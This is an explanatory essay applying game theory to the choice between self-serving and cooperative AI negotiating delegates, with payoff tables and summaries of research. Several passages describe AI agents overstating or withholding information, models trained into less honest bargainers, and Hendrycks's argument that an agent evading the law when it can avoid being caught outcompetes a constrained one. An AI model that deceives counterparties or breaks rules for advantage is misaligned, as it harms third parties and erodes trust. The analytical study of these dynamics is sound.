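# Choosing a self-serving AI delegate: prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

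## The choice of a delegate and the two games that may describe it

A person or firm (the *principal*) that lets an AI agent (its *delegate*) bargain, trade or share resources for it has to decide how hard that agent should push. A *self-serving* delegate takes every gain it can get, including gains at other people's expense, while a *cooperative* one forgoes some of them so that both sides end up better off. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are two simple models that might fit this decision. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-serving delegate is the better choice whatever other principals do, whereas in an assurance game it is better only if they have chosen self-serving delegates too.

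Firms already face the choice of a delegate. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), AI agents now negotiate supplier contracts, and companies have to work out how much authority to give them.

Suppose two manufacturers buy the same scarce component from one supplier, which divides its stock each month according to what each firm says it needs. Each firm has a purchasing agent report its needs, and must choose between an agent that reports honestly and one that overstates. If both agents are honest, the components go where they are most useful and each firm earns 3 (in units of $100,000). If only one overstates, its firm earns 5, while the other firm runs short and earns 0. If both overstate, the supplier learns nothing from the reports and splits the stock blindly, and each firm earns 1.

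*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) classified what AI buyers in supply-chain bargaining disclosed about their private information. Two types of buyer told the truth about it in 52.1% and 48.2% of their turns on average, and posed as the other type in only 1.4% and 4.0%. In nearly all the remaining turns, they disclosed nothing about it. In practice, the alternative to an honest agent may therefore often be one that withholds information rather than one that lies, and it is still self-serving if its silence harms the other side.

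### The base game and the selection game

The example contains two games. The firms first pick their purchasing agents in the *selection game*, and the agents then send their reports in the *base game*. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for large language models (LLMs), the systems on which most current agents run. The paper tests ten LLMs on five classical games, including chicken, in which each side may dare or yield and the worst outcome for both is when both dare. Granite4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger model of the same family never did. In the paper's phrase, "choosing a model is choosing a strategy", since a firm that picks among these three has more or less picked its move in advance.

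The payoffs of the selection game are found by playing the base game with every pair of delegates and recording what each principal gets. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, do this with 13 models. Two principals each choose a model, and their payoffs come from recorded games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion between those models. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, imagine a "preference selection game" in which people set their agents' goals directly, instead of choosing a model, and the agents then bargain. They warn of a race to the bottom that would destroy part of the value being bargained over.

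If each delegate is either always honest or always overstates, the selection game has the same payoffs as the base game. If delegates can adjust to the delegate they meet, the payoffs may differ. The selection game can then be something other than a prisoner's dilemma, even if the base game is one.

### The payoff table

The table gives the payoff to the principal whose choice is on the left. The same table applies to the other principal. The letters are the standard ones for temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and sucker's payoff (S), as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

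| | Other principal picks a cooperative delegate | Other principal picks a self-serving delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks a cooperative delegate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Picks a self-serving delegate** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A *best reply* is the choice that does best against a given choice by the others. If the other firm has an honest agent, an overstating agent earns 5 where an honest one would earn 3, so the best reply is to overstate. If the other firm's agent overstates, overstating earns 1 where honesty would earn 0, so overstating is again the best reply. The self-serving delegate is therefore *strictly dominant* for both firms, meaning that it beats every alternative whatever the others do.

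A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one in this table is for both firms to choose self-serving delegates. If both chose cooperative delegates, either firm could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching. The dilemma is that both firms would prefer 3 each to the 1 each they get in equilibrium. Its general form is T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work. A firm can therefore work out that a self-serving delegate is its better choice without knowing what its rival wants.

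Suppose instead that the two manufacturers are partners, one making the motor and the other the casing of the same machine. A firm that takes too many components leaves its partner short, and few machines get finished. Suppose this lowers T from 5 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Honesty is now the best reply to an honest agent, because 3 beats 2, but overstating is still the best reply to an overstating agent, because 1 beats 0. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one with two cooperative delegates and one with two self-serving ones. This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone.

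It follows that as long as P > S, a single comparison separates the two games. P > S means that a principal facing a self-serving delegate does better with a self-serving delegate of its own, so mutual defection is an equilibrium in either game. What remains open is the best reply to a cooperative delegate, and that depends on whether T or R is larger. (If they are exactly equal, a principal loses nothing by switching, and cooperation is stable only in the weak sense that nobody has a reason to leave it.)

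P > S is itself an assumption about the world. If two overstated orders led the supplier to drop both firms, going short for a month might well be better than matching the bluff. Allowing for both orderings of P and S gives four games, provided that R > P throughout:

| Game | Against a cooperative delegate | Against a self-serving delegate | Equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R: defect | P > S: defect | Both self-serving |
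| Assurance game | R > T: cooperate | P > S: defect | Both cooperative, or both self-serving |
| Chicken | T > R: defect | S > P: cooperate | One of each |
| Harmony | R > T: cooperate | S > P: cooperate | Both cooperative |

In harmony cooperation is strictly dominant and there is no dilemma left to solve.

The condition R > P, which makes mutual cooperation worth wanting, also needs some support. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) studied language models haggling over a price and found that training both buyer and seller for bargaining gain lowered their total welfare compared with the untrained agents. But the outcome also favoured the seller, so the study is good evidence that two hard bargainers have less to share and weaker evidence that each ends up worse off, as R > P requires.

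### What moves T below R

Raising the value of cooperation does not always turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Suppose each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k greater than 1. If both hand over their caps, each gets R = kV. If only one does, the other has both caps and gets T = V + kV. The difference T − R is V, so however large k is, a person does better by keeping their cap when the other hands theirs over. Delegates that trade favours of this kind, where the giver gets nothing out of its own gift, are in a prisoner's dilemma.

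The game can be different when the two sides produce something together. *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) examines how the game within a group depends on the way members' contributions to a shared good add up. When later contributions add more than earlier ones, a half-supported project is worth little, so T and S, the payoffs when only one side cooperates, both fall. Once T falls below R, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The motor and the casing are an example. Heckathorn also shows that the game can become harmony if the shared good is valuable enough that a contributor gains more from its own contribution than it gives up, even when it contributes alone.

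The choice is an assurance game only if R > T for both principals. Suppose that R > T for the motor maker, but T > R for the casing maker because it can resell surplus components at a high price. The casing maker will choose a self-serving delegate whatever the motor maker does. If the motor maker knows this, it will also choose a self-serving delegate, because P > S. It would have cooperated if it had expected the casing maker to cooperate.

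### Isolation and assurance among many principals

Markets for AI delegates will usually have more than two principals. Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) distinguishes the two games for groups of any size, calling them the isolation paradox and the assurance problem. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which defection is strictly dominant even though everyone would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In the assurance problem, cooperation is the best reply if and only if all the others cooperate.

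Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, puts this in a form that is easy to check. Let γ (gamma) be the share of players who cooperate, running from 0 to 1. Write u(C, γ) for the payoff to a player who cooperates when the share is γ, and u(D, γ) for the payoff to one who defects. In both problems u(D, γ) is the larger for every γ below 1. They differ at one point only:

- isolation paradox: u(D, 1) > u(C, 1)
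- assurance problem: u(C, 1) > u(D, 1)

With two players, there is only one other person, so the share γ of *others* who cooperate is either 0 or 1. Then u(C, 1) is R, u(D, 1) is T, u(C, 0) is S and u(D, 0) is P. Comparing the payoffs at γ = 1 therefore means comparing T with R, as before.

A large group raises a difficulty that a pair does not. One player among a great many has practically no effect on γ, so if defection is the better choice at every share just below 1, and payoffs change smoothly, it cannot become the worse choice at 1. Hammond therefore has to let the payoff from cooperating jump upward when everyone cooperates, for instance because universal observance strengthens the rule. Such an assurance problem is very fragile, because a small but noticeable minority of self-serving delegates makes defection the best reply for everyone else. Assurance games also include the probably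 many real cases in which cooperation becomes the better choice at some lower share (the *tipping share*) and remains so above it.

### Self-serving aims and self-serving conduct

"Self-serving" can describe a delegate's *objective* or its *conduct*, and one does not guarantee the other. The objective is self-serving if the delegate cares only about its own principal's payoff, and the conduct is self-serving if the delegate defects. A delegate with a self-serving objective will always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma where neither side's move can affect the other's. In a base game with R > T, the same delegate will cooperate with an agent it expects to cooperate, because it gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. It may also cooperate when the parties will meet again and the other side can retaliate.

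Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, build a model that distinguishes choosing an AI that can defect from choosing one that will. Users in the model choose between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one, which can cooperate or defect. "Moral" describes only the moves the AI is permitted to make; the AI need not have preferences. An unconstrained AI does what its user would want in the circumstances, and some users want to cooperate if they are confident enough that the other side will, so an unconstrained AI may still cooperate.

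Selfish aims often lead to selfish conduct. In *Used Car Salesbots*, training a model for bargaining gain made it a stronger and less honest bargainer. But the connection has to be shown for each setting. The self-serving delegate in the payoff table always defects, and an argument that a selfish *objective* is advantageous does not prove that constant defection is.

### What depends on the answer

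Suppose every principal correctly believes that all the others have chosen cooperative delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each would gain 2 by switching to a self-serving delegate, and so has a reason to defect. In the assurance game, where T is 2, each would lose 1 by switching, and so has a reason to keep the cooperative one.

The diagnosis matters in practice because, as *Diagnosing Social Dilemmas* notes in general terms, different incentive structures may require different solutions. A prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, so trust cannot sustain cooperation and something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine or a binding contract. In an assurance game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and well-founded confidence that others will cooperate is enough to sustain it without enforcement. Principals may still fail to reach it, because mutual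 defection is also stable and may look safer.

Principals will seldom know the full payoff table. In the setting that Mammadli and colleagues study, a firm sees neither which model its opponent has fielded nor what it would have earned with a different model. Firms are therefore likely to mistake one game for the other, and the harm depends on which mistake they make. If they publish pledges of honest reporting in a prisoner's dilemma, they show bluffers whom to exploit. If they set up an inspectorate in an assurance game, they may be paying for policing when a credible announcement would have been enough.

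## The argument that a self-serving delegate is the better choice whatever others do

The simplest case for seeing the choice of a delegate as a prisoner's dilemma rests on five premises:

- The base game is itself a prisoner's dilemma, so T > R > P > S.
- Principals count only their own material payoff.
- Each delegate's conduct is fixed. A cooperative delegate always cooperates and a self-serving one always defects, whomever it meets.
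- One principal's choice of delegate does not change what the others choose.
- The delegates deal once, and neither side can refuse to deal.

Because each delegate's conduct is fixed, as with the manufacturers' purchasing agents, each pair of delegates receives the payoffs of the matching pair of moves in the base game. The delegates deal once and nobody can walk away, so no later gains or losses change these payoffs, and the principals compare only material payoffs. The selection game is therefore an exact copy of the base game. This would be true for any base game, but the self-serving delegate is strictly dominant here because T > R > P > S.

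Let q be the probability that the other principal has picked a cooperative delegate. The expected gain from fielding a self-serving delegate instead of a cooperative one is

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from choosing the self-serving delegate is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. This is positive for every q, so a principal doesn't need to predict what others will do. For the partner manufacturers, where T is only 2, the gain is 1 − 2q, so the self-serving delegate is better only if q is below one half. Both calculations assume that the choices are independent, so q is the same whichever delegate the principal picks.

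### What follows if a premise fails

If principals care about more than money, the base game can be a prisoner's dilemma in material payoffs even though the choice of delegate is no longer one for some of them. A principal who places an extra value of more than 2 on mutual cooperation prefers it to a temptation payoff of 5. Some people in Ao and Wu's model have such preferences.

The argument assumes that a delegate behaves the same way whoever it faces, which is a strong assumption for software that can inspect or remember its counterpart. Suppose a delegate cooperates only with delegates it takes to be cooperative. A recognisably self-serving delegate that meets it gets the mutual-defection payoff, P = 1, and cannot get the temptation payoff, T. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium of the selection game.

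The two choices remain independent even if one principal publicly commits to a delegate with fixed conduct before the other chooses. The second principal still does better with a self-serving delegate, because T > R and P > S, so the first gains nothing by committing to a cooperative one. Removing the independence would take a link that makes the two choices move together. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy or near-copy of itself. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should cooperate, because if it does, it can expect its copy to cooperate too, whereas under causal decision theory it should defect, because its move does not cause the copy's. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, so an appeal to copies does not refute the dominance argument for someone who accepts the causal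 view.

Repeated dealings can also change which choice is better. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies language models in a simulated AI development race. It reports that playing "Unsafe" strictly dominates playing "Safe" in any single round, but unsafe rounds raise the risk of a setback for whoever wins the race. In the paper's benchmark evolutionary model, the most common strategy at a risk setting of 0.10 is to play Unsafe throughout. At 0.60 it is to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 0.90 it is to start Safe and then copy. Part of this shift comes from the risk that a racer's own unsafe play poses to its winnings, rather than from the threat of retaliation.

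A self-serving delegate never collects T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, if everyone refuses to deal with it. Ao and Wu find that a right to refuse partners makes universal use of their cooperation-only AI an equilibrium, though other equilibria remain.

### "Whatever others do" and "because others do"

People often say that competition drives out cooperative delegates, but this can mean two things. A manager who says "we would use a hard-bargaining agent whatever our rivals did" is making a dominance claim, which requires both T > R and P > S. If the manager instead says "we must use one because our rivals do", the claim is only that P > S, which is also true in an assurance game. An industry in which every firm uses a self-serving agent and complains of having no choice could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma or in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game. To find out which,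 one would have to ask what a firm would do if it were sure that its rivals' agents were cooperative.

The word "outcompete" is also confusing because it can mean either earning more than the other side or earning more than one would have otherwise. In the partners' assurance game, a firm whose agent overstates its needs to an honest partner earns 2 while the partner earns 0, but the firm would have earned 3 with an honest agent.

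Coming out ahead does matter if the two sides also compete for survival or for the same customers. Suppose each firm cares only about its lead over the other. If both delegates are cooperative or both are self-serving, each firm's lead is 0. If only one is self-serving, its firm leads by 2. Choosing a self-serving delegate is now strictly dominant, even though the monetary payoffs haven't changed. Competition can therefore turn an assurance game into one where self-serving delegates are dominant, but only if the competing firms are the same ones whose delegates deal with each other. A motor maker and a casing maker who sell one machine together have little reason to want a lead over each other.

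### Hendrycks's claim that constrained AI loses

The idea that competition selects against constrained AI goes back to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, since firms will adapt many different agents from earlier ones and copy those that perform best. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one told "never break the law", because it can also break the law when doing so is useful and safe, even if that is rare. So even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less altruistic AIs built by others will outcompete them.

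Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a special sense, to mean conduct that spreads an AI's own information, often at others' expense. An AI that is kind to other AIs but not to humans counts as selfish. Hendrycks also accepts that AIs might come to reciprocate with each other, so his main fear, that humans will lose out to AIs, could come true even if delegates cooperate well with one another. The argument from options is the one that matters for choosing a delegate.

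That argument is sound as long as the other side's move stays the same, because an extra option cannot lower the best payoff available against a given move. In a prisoner's dilemma, the unconstrained delegate always gains from being able to defect. It gets T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. In an assurance game, it gains only against a defector, because its best move against a cooperator is to cooperate, which earns the same R that a constrained delegate gets. The unconstrained delegate is therefore never the worse choice against a given move in either game. The further claim that an AI that always defects wins also requires T > R and a response from the other side that doesn't depend on the constraint. Ao and Wu object that a visible constraint can change how others respond.

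Hendrycks draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith to argue that a population of altruists does not last, because selfish individuals who exploit them will be fitter. This is something like T > R, which a dominance argument needs to cover the case where everyone else cooperates. But it describes a tendency in nature and would have to be shown for a given market. Hendrycks's example of an arms race establishes only P > S. Military leaders accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons because they are certain to lose the war if they hold back while their opponents do not. If their opponents held back too, the leaders might prefer not to run a 10% risk of catastrophe.

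Competition alone also does not determine which traits selection favors. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty agents solve arithmetic problems for pay. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. The experimenters replaced agents that went bankrupt with altered copies of the most profitable ones. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for every token (a small piece of text) an agent produced. The agents had no information about the payment rule, and a control condition without selection produced no statistically significant change.

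The collapse in the second market supports part of Hendrycks's case, because a harmful trait spread without anyone intending or directly rewarding it. But the agents never dealt with one another, and each earned its money from its own answers. The experiment therefore had no temptation or sucker's payoff, and did not test whether an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator.

In a theoretical model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection favours AI conduct that benefits humans only if people's responses reward that conduct specifically and accurately enough. Benefits that all lines of AI share do not have this effect. The same reasoning applies to delegates. If customers grow richer and spend more with every firm, T and R rise by the same amount, so the temptation to defect is unchanged. R rises relative to T if customers move their business to firms with cooperative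 agents.

The main published critique, Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, compares AI development to the domestication of animals. It argues that people with foresight do the selecting and may select for docility and obedience, so even a fiercely competitive market need not produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. Their argument works better against the fear of an AI takeover than against the dominance argument, because a principal can want a delegate that obeys the principal and is ruthless toward everyone else. Hendrycks doubts that people select freely, since they mostly choose what keeps them competitive. If R > T, however, a principal surrounded by cooperative delegates stays competitive by using a cooperative delegate too.

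### The Traveler's Dilemma

Cooperation can unravel completely even if no self-serving choice is dominant. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with two AI agents that each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is this quality, plus 4 if its own part is lower, or plus 2 if the parts are equal. The people who use the service want it to be as good as possible, and the agents want nearly the same. One can also think of each agent as perfectly loyal to its own principal, where the principals are two groups of people whose interests differ slightly.

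If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. The best reply to 6 is 5, the best reply to 5 is 4, and so on down to 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Game theorists call this the Traveler's Dilemma.

Choosing 0 is not a dominant strategy. Against an agent that chooses 7, it earns 4, while 7 would earn 9. Choosing 6 only *weakly* dominates choosing 7, because it earns more if the other agent chooses 7 (10 rather than 9) or 6 (8 rather than 6), but the same if the other agent chooses 5 or less. Once both agents have ruled out 7, choosing 5 weakly dominates choosing 6. This procedure, called *iterated* dominance, leaves only 0 after seven steps.

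The result does not depend on the ties. An agent that chooses 6 with probability 0.8, and 4 and 0 with probability 0.1 each, earns strictly more on average than an agent that chooses 7, whatever the other agent does. The margin is small (for example, 9.2 against 9 if the other agent chooses 7), but it means that no belief about the other agent can justify choosing 7. Similar mixtures then eliminate 6 and the rest.

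Iterated dominance requires a principal to know much more than its own payoffs, because each side must expect the other to rule out 7, expect the other to expect the same of it, and so on through the remaining steps. A principal who thinks the other side will probably stay at 7 should choose 6, which is a mild betrayal and far from the worst outcome. But AI agents might reach 0 without this reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms, which adjust an agent's behaviour to raise its own payoff, would converge there.

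The example also shows that the diagnosis depends on which delegates are on offer. Suppose each principal has to choose between just two delegates, one that always delivers quality 7 and one that always delivers some lower quality:

| Lower quality on offer | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | Borderline (T = R) |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 | Assurance game |
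| 0 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 0 | Assurance game |

A principal that can only choose between full quality and a drastic cut is in an assurance game. If it can cut quality slightly, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and it faces the same dilemma at every lower level of quality, so small cuts can add up to an outcome that neither side would have chosen in one step. A firm that can make small adjustments to its agent's instructions may therefore face a worse problem than one that has to choose between an honest agent and a blatantly dishonest one.

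Making each delegate more loyal to its principal does not solve this. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves that even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always plays a best reply, the only equilibrium can fall arbitrarily far short of the best result for the principals.

### When a few providers choose for everyone

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine whether AI providers would avoid the waste of mutual defection if a few of them supplied delegates to many principals. The paper does not present the model as a description of current AI systems. The base game has different roles, such as buyer and seller. Each provider guides a share of the clients in one or more roles and tries to maximize its clients' total payoff. Clients follow their provider's instructions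 and are matched at random, and no provider can tell which other provider is guiding a client's opponent.

Shaki and colleagues prove that if every provider guides clients in only one role, a one-shot game among providers has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. A provider that guides only buyers, for example, cannot influence sellers, so it does best for its clients by telling each buyer to play a best reply to the sellers' behaviour, as a well-informed buyer would do alone. The same is true of providers that guide sellers, so the behaviour in each role is a best reply to the behaviour in the other, as in a Nash equilibrium of the base game. If the base game is a prisoner's dilemma, all clients still defect, so moving the choice from users to providers does not by itself create cooperation. If it is an assurance game, both of its stable outcomes remain possible.

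Defecting may no longer be the better choice once a provider guides clients in both roles, because some of its clients then meet each other and its instructions affect what they encounter. Shaki and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −2, P = −4 and S = −5, in which one provider guides 90% of the clients in each role and a second provider guides the other 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other and average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. If it had told them all to defect, they would have averaged −4. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and average −0.4.

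A provider can therefore serve both roles and still defect, as the small provider does. With these payoffs, telling all its clients to cooperate is a provider's best response to a defecting rival only if that provider guides more than half of those in each role.

This cooperation depends on the large provider's clients following its recommendation and not switching providers. Any one of them would do better by defecting, or by moving to the small provider, where the average loss is 0.4 instead of 2.3. Shaki and colleagues hold the providers' shares fixed, but note that in practice users may switch. If enough of them did, the large provider would lose the majority that made cooperation worth recommending.

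## Delegates that respond to the delegate they meet

The dominance argument can fail if principals can choose a *conditional* delegate, one that withholds cooperation from delegates it takes to be self-serving. A prisoner's dilemma between the delegates may then become an assurance game between the principals. This depends on how reliably a conditional delegate can tell whether another delegate is self-serving, and on what it does when it can't tell.

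### Cooperating when in doubt

Suppose each principal chooses between a self-serving delegate and a conditional delegate that recognises a self-serving one with probability q. The conditional delegate defects if it recognises a self-serving delegate and cooperates otherwise. Two conditional delegates never suspect each other. The base game is still a one-off prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the payoffs to the principal on the left are:

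| | Other principal picks a conditional delegate | Other principal picks a self-serving delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks a conditional delegate** | R = 3 | qP + (1 − q)S = q |
| **Picks a self-serving delegate** | qP + (1 − q)T = 5 − 4q | P = 1 |

If the other principal has a conditional delegate, a conditional delegate is the best reply when R > qP + (1 − q)T, which rearranges to

q > (T − R)/(T − P).

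The numerator is what a self-serving delegate gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the denominator is what it loses if its counterpart recognises it. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. Against a self-serving delegate, a conditional one earns q, which is less than 1 unless recognition is perfect. The selection game is therefore an assurance game when q is between one half and 1, and a prisoner's dilemma when q is below one half.

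If the manufacturers' purchasing agents could spot an overstating counterpart four times in five, an overstating agent would earn 1.8 on average against a conditional one, while a second conditional agent would earn 3. The recognition rate needed to make overstating the worse choice rises with the temptation payoff, T. If T were 9 instead of 5, the agents would have to spot an overstating counterpart more than three times in four.

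Checking usually costs something, and with even a small cost, universal use of conditional delegates is no longer an equilibrium. If every delegate is conditional, the checks never find a self-serving one, so a principal could save the cost by fielding a delegate that cooperates with everybody and still earn R. Once enough principals have dropped the checks, self-serving delegates become profitable again.

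### Defecting when in doubt

A more suspicious conditional delegate defects unless it recognises a cooperative partner. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, a tough lawyer or no lawyer, and lawyers know each other's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive, even towards a spouse who has no lawyer.

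With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a flexible lawyer facing another flexible lawyer earns 3 for its client, while a tough one would earn 1. Both types earn 1 against a tough lawyer or an aggressive spouse without a lawyer, and both earn 5 against a spouse who appears alone and cooperates. The flexible lawyer is therefore *weakly* dominant. A spouse who cooperates without checking gets 0 against a flexible lawyer, so nobody gains by dropping the checks either.

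This result holds only if tough lawyers cannot pass as flexible. Suppose a self-serving delegate can pass as cooperative with probability m. It then earns 1 + 4m on average against a conditional delegate, which earns 1 − m. These are the payoffs in the table above with q = 1 − m. If m is above zero, choosing a conditional delegate is no longer weakly dominant, because a principal facing a self-serving delegate does better with a self-serving delegate of its own. The selection game is an assurance game if m is below one half and a prisoner's dilemma if it is above.

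Failing to recognise a genuine partner is a milder error. If two conditional delegates each recognise the other with probability r, independently, each earns 1 + 3r − r² on average, or 2.76 when r is 0.8. This is well above the 1 that a self-serving delegate earns when it cannot disguise itself. But recognition failures lower the maximum level of mimicry at which cooperation can survive, in this case from 0.5 to 0.44.

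Mimicry is also the error that principals have a reason to cause. In *Observable Strategies*, Wärneryd (2009) argues that players have an incentive to lie when they report their own strategies, and that evolution is unlikely to favour honest outward signs of cooperativeness. If every conditional cooperator had a visible sign, such as a green beard, defectors with the same sign would do better than anyone.

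### Recognising a defector by its first defection

Repeated dealings can do the work of recognition. Suppose that after each round the same two delegates meet again with probability δ (delta), so that they deal for 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The conditional delegate cooperates until the other side defects, and defects from then on. Against it, a self-serving delegate earns T in the first round and P in every later one. Its expected total, divided by the expected number of rounds, is

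(1 − δ)T + δP.

This is the self-serving delegate's payoff from the one-off game, with δ in place of q. The same substitution gives the conditional delegate's payoff against a self-serving one, so the threshold is again (T − R)/(T − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one half, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average.

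Weak recognition and a short relationship can together make cooperation the better choice for a self-serving delegate. If a conditional delegate recognises a self-serving one in advance with probability 0.3, and the chance of another round is also 0.3, the self-serving delegate earns an average of 2.96, just under the 3 it would earn by cooperating. With only one of these, it would still earn more by not cooperating.

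A more forgiving delegate needs a longer relationship to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, so a rival can defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then return to mutual cooperation. That rival gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 twice, which leaves it better off unless δ is at least two thirds. The argument also assumes that the end is uncertain. If both sides know which round is the last, a delegate that maximises its principal's payoff will defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then brings no later benefit, so the delegate defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

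The thresholds for recognition and repetition do not depend on the sucker's payoff S. Blonski and Spagnolo's *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* finds that once this payoff is taken into account, cooperation in the repeated game is often implausible even where it is an equilibrium. This concerns how principals choose between two stable outcomes.

### Public contracts with agents

Economists worked out much of this theory for human delegates such as managers, lawyers and sales staff. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, set out the usual order of events:

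1. Each principal offers its agent a contract that fixes the agent's pay for every possible outcome, and the agent accepts or refuses.
2. All the contracts become public.
3. The agents choose their moves in the base game.
4. Everyone observes the outcome, and the principals pay their agents.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove in *Observable Contracts* that any Pareto optimal outcome of the base game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of such a delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are best replies to each other at every stage, including stages reached only if someone deviates, which rules out empty threats.

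Their proof uses what Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, calls target contracts. The agent's pay depends on its principal's payoff but stops rising once that payoff reaches the level joint maximisation would give, which is 3 in the manufacturers' prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent receives a small commission on its firm's payoff up to 3 and nothing beyond that. An agent facing a cooperator then has no reason to defect, because raising its firm's payoff from 3 to 5 would not raise its own pay. Against a defector, it still prefers to defect, because its firm gets 1 instead of 0.

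Now suppose one firm offers an ordinary commission that keeps rising, hoping to earn 5. Its agent will defect whatever the other agent does. The other agent has read the contract and expects this, so it defects too, and the deviating firm earns 1 instead of 3. The target contract therefore turns a human agent into a conditional delegate, and a firm facing that contract does best to offer the same one.

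In this small example, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome under two more assumptions. The first is that two agents with target contracts settle on the outcome that pays both of them more. They could also both defect, since each prefers to defect against a defector. The second is that firms avoid weakly dominated contracts. This rules out the equilibrium in which both firms offer the ordinary commission, because the target contract weakly dominates it.

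Public contracts can also make matters worse if they do not let delegates respond in the right way. Polo and Tedeschi discuss two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make, with the price falling as total output rises. In the standard model, each owner can reward its manager only for their own firm's revenue and costs. Each owner then makes its manager more aggressive than the owner would be, and each firm produces 2(a − c)/5b, where a is the highest price anyone would pay, b is the rate at which the price falls with output and c is the cost per unit. Each firm then earns 28% less than if the owners had made the decisions themselves.

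These contracts let an owner raise or lower its manager's output overall, but not change how strongly the manager reacts to the rival's output. If the manager's pay can also depend on the rival firm's profit, owners can set that reaction too. Polo and Tedeschi prove that in this setting, any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself can be an equilibrium. Such results, which economists call *folk theorems*, show that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen, because many worse outcomes are also equilibria.

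In this example, "cooperation" between firms means higher prices for their customers. Szentes (2013) shows in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* that principals can collude to reach the outcome a monopolist would choose when they deal exclusively with their agents and can make their contracts depend on one another.

Merzoni points out that target contracts pay an agent the same for a wide range of actions, so they fail if the principal has to motivate an agent whose effort it can't see. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, avoids this problem by letting contracts depend directly on each other, and proves a folk theorem that holds even when agents' actions are hidden.

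### Hidden contracts and secret changes

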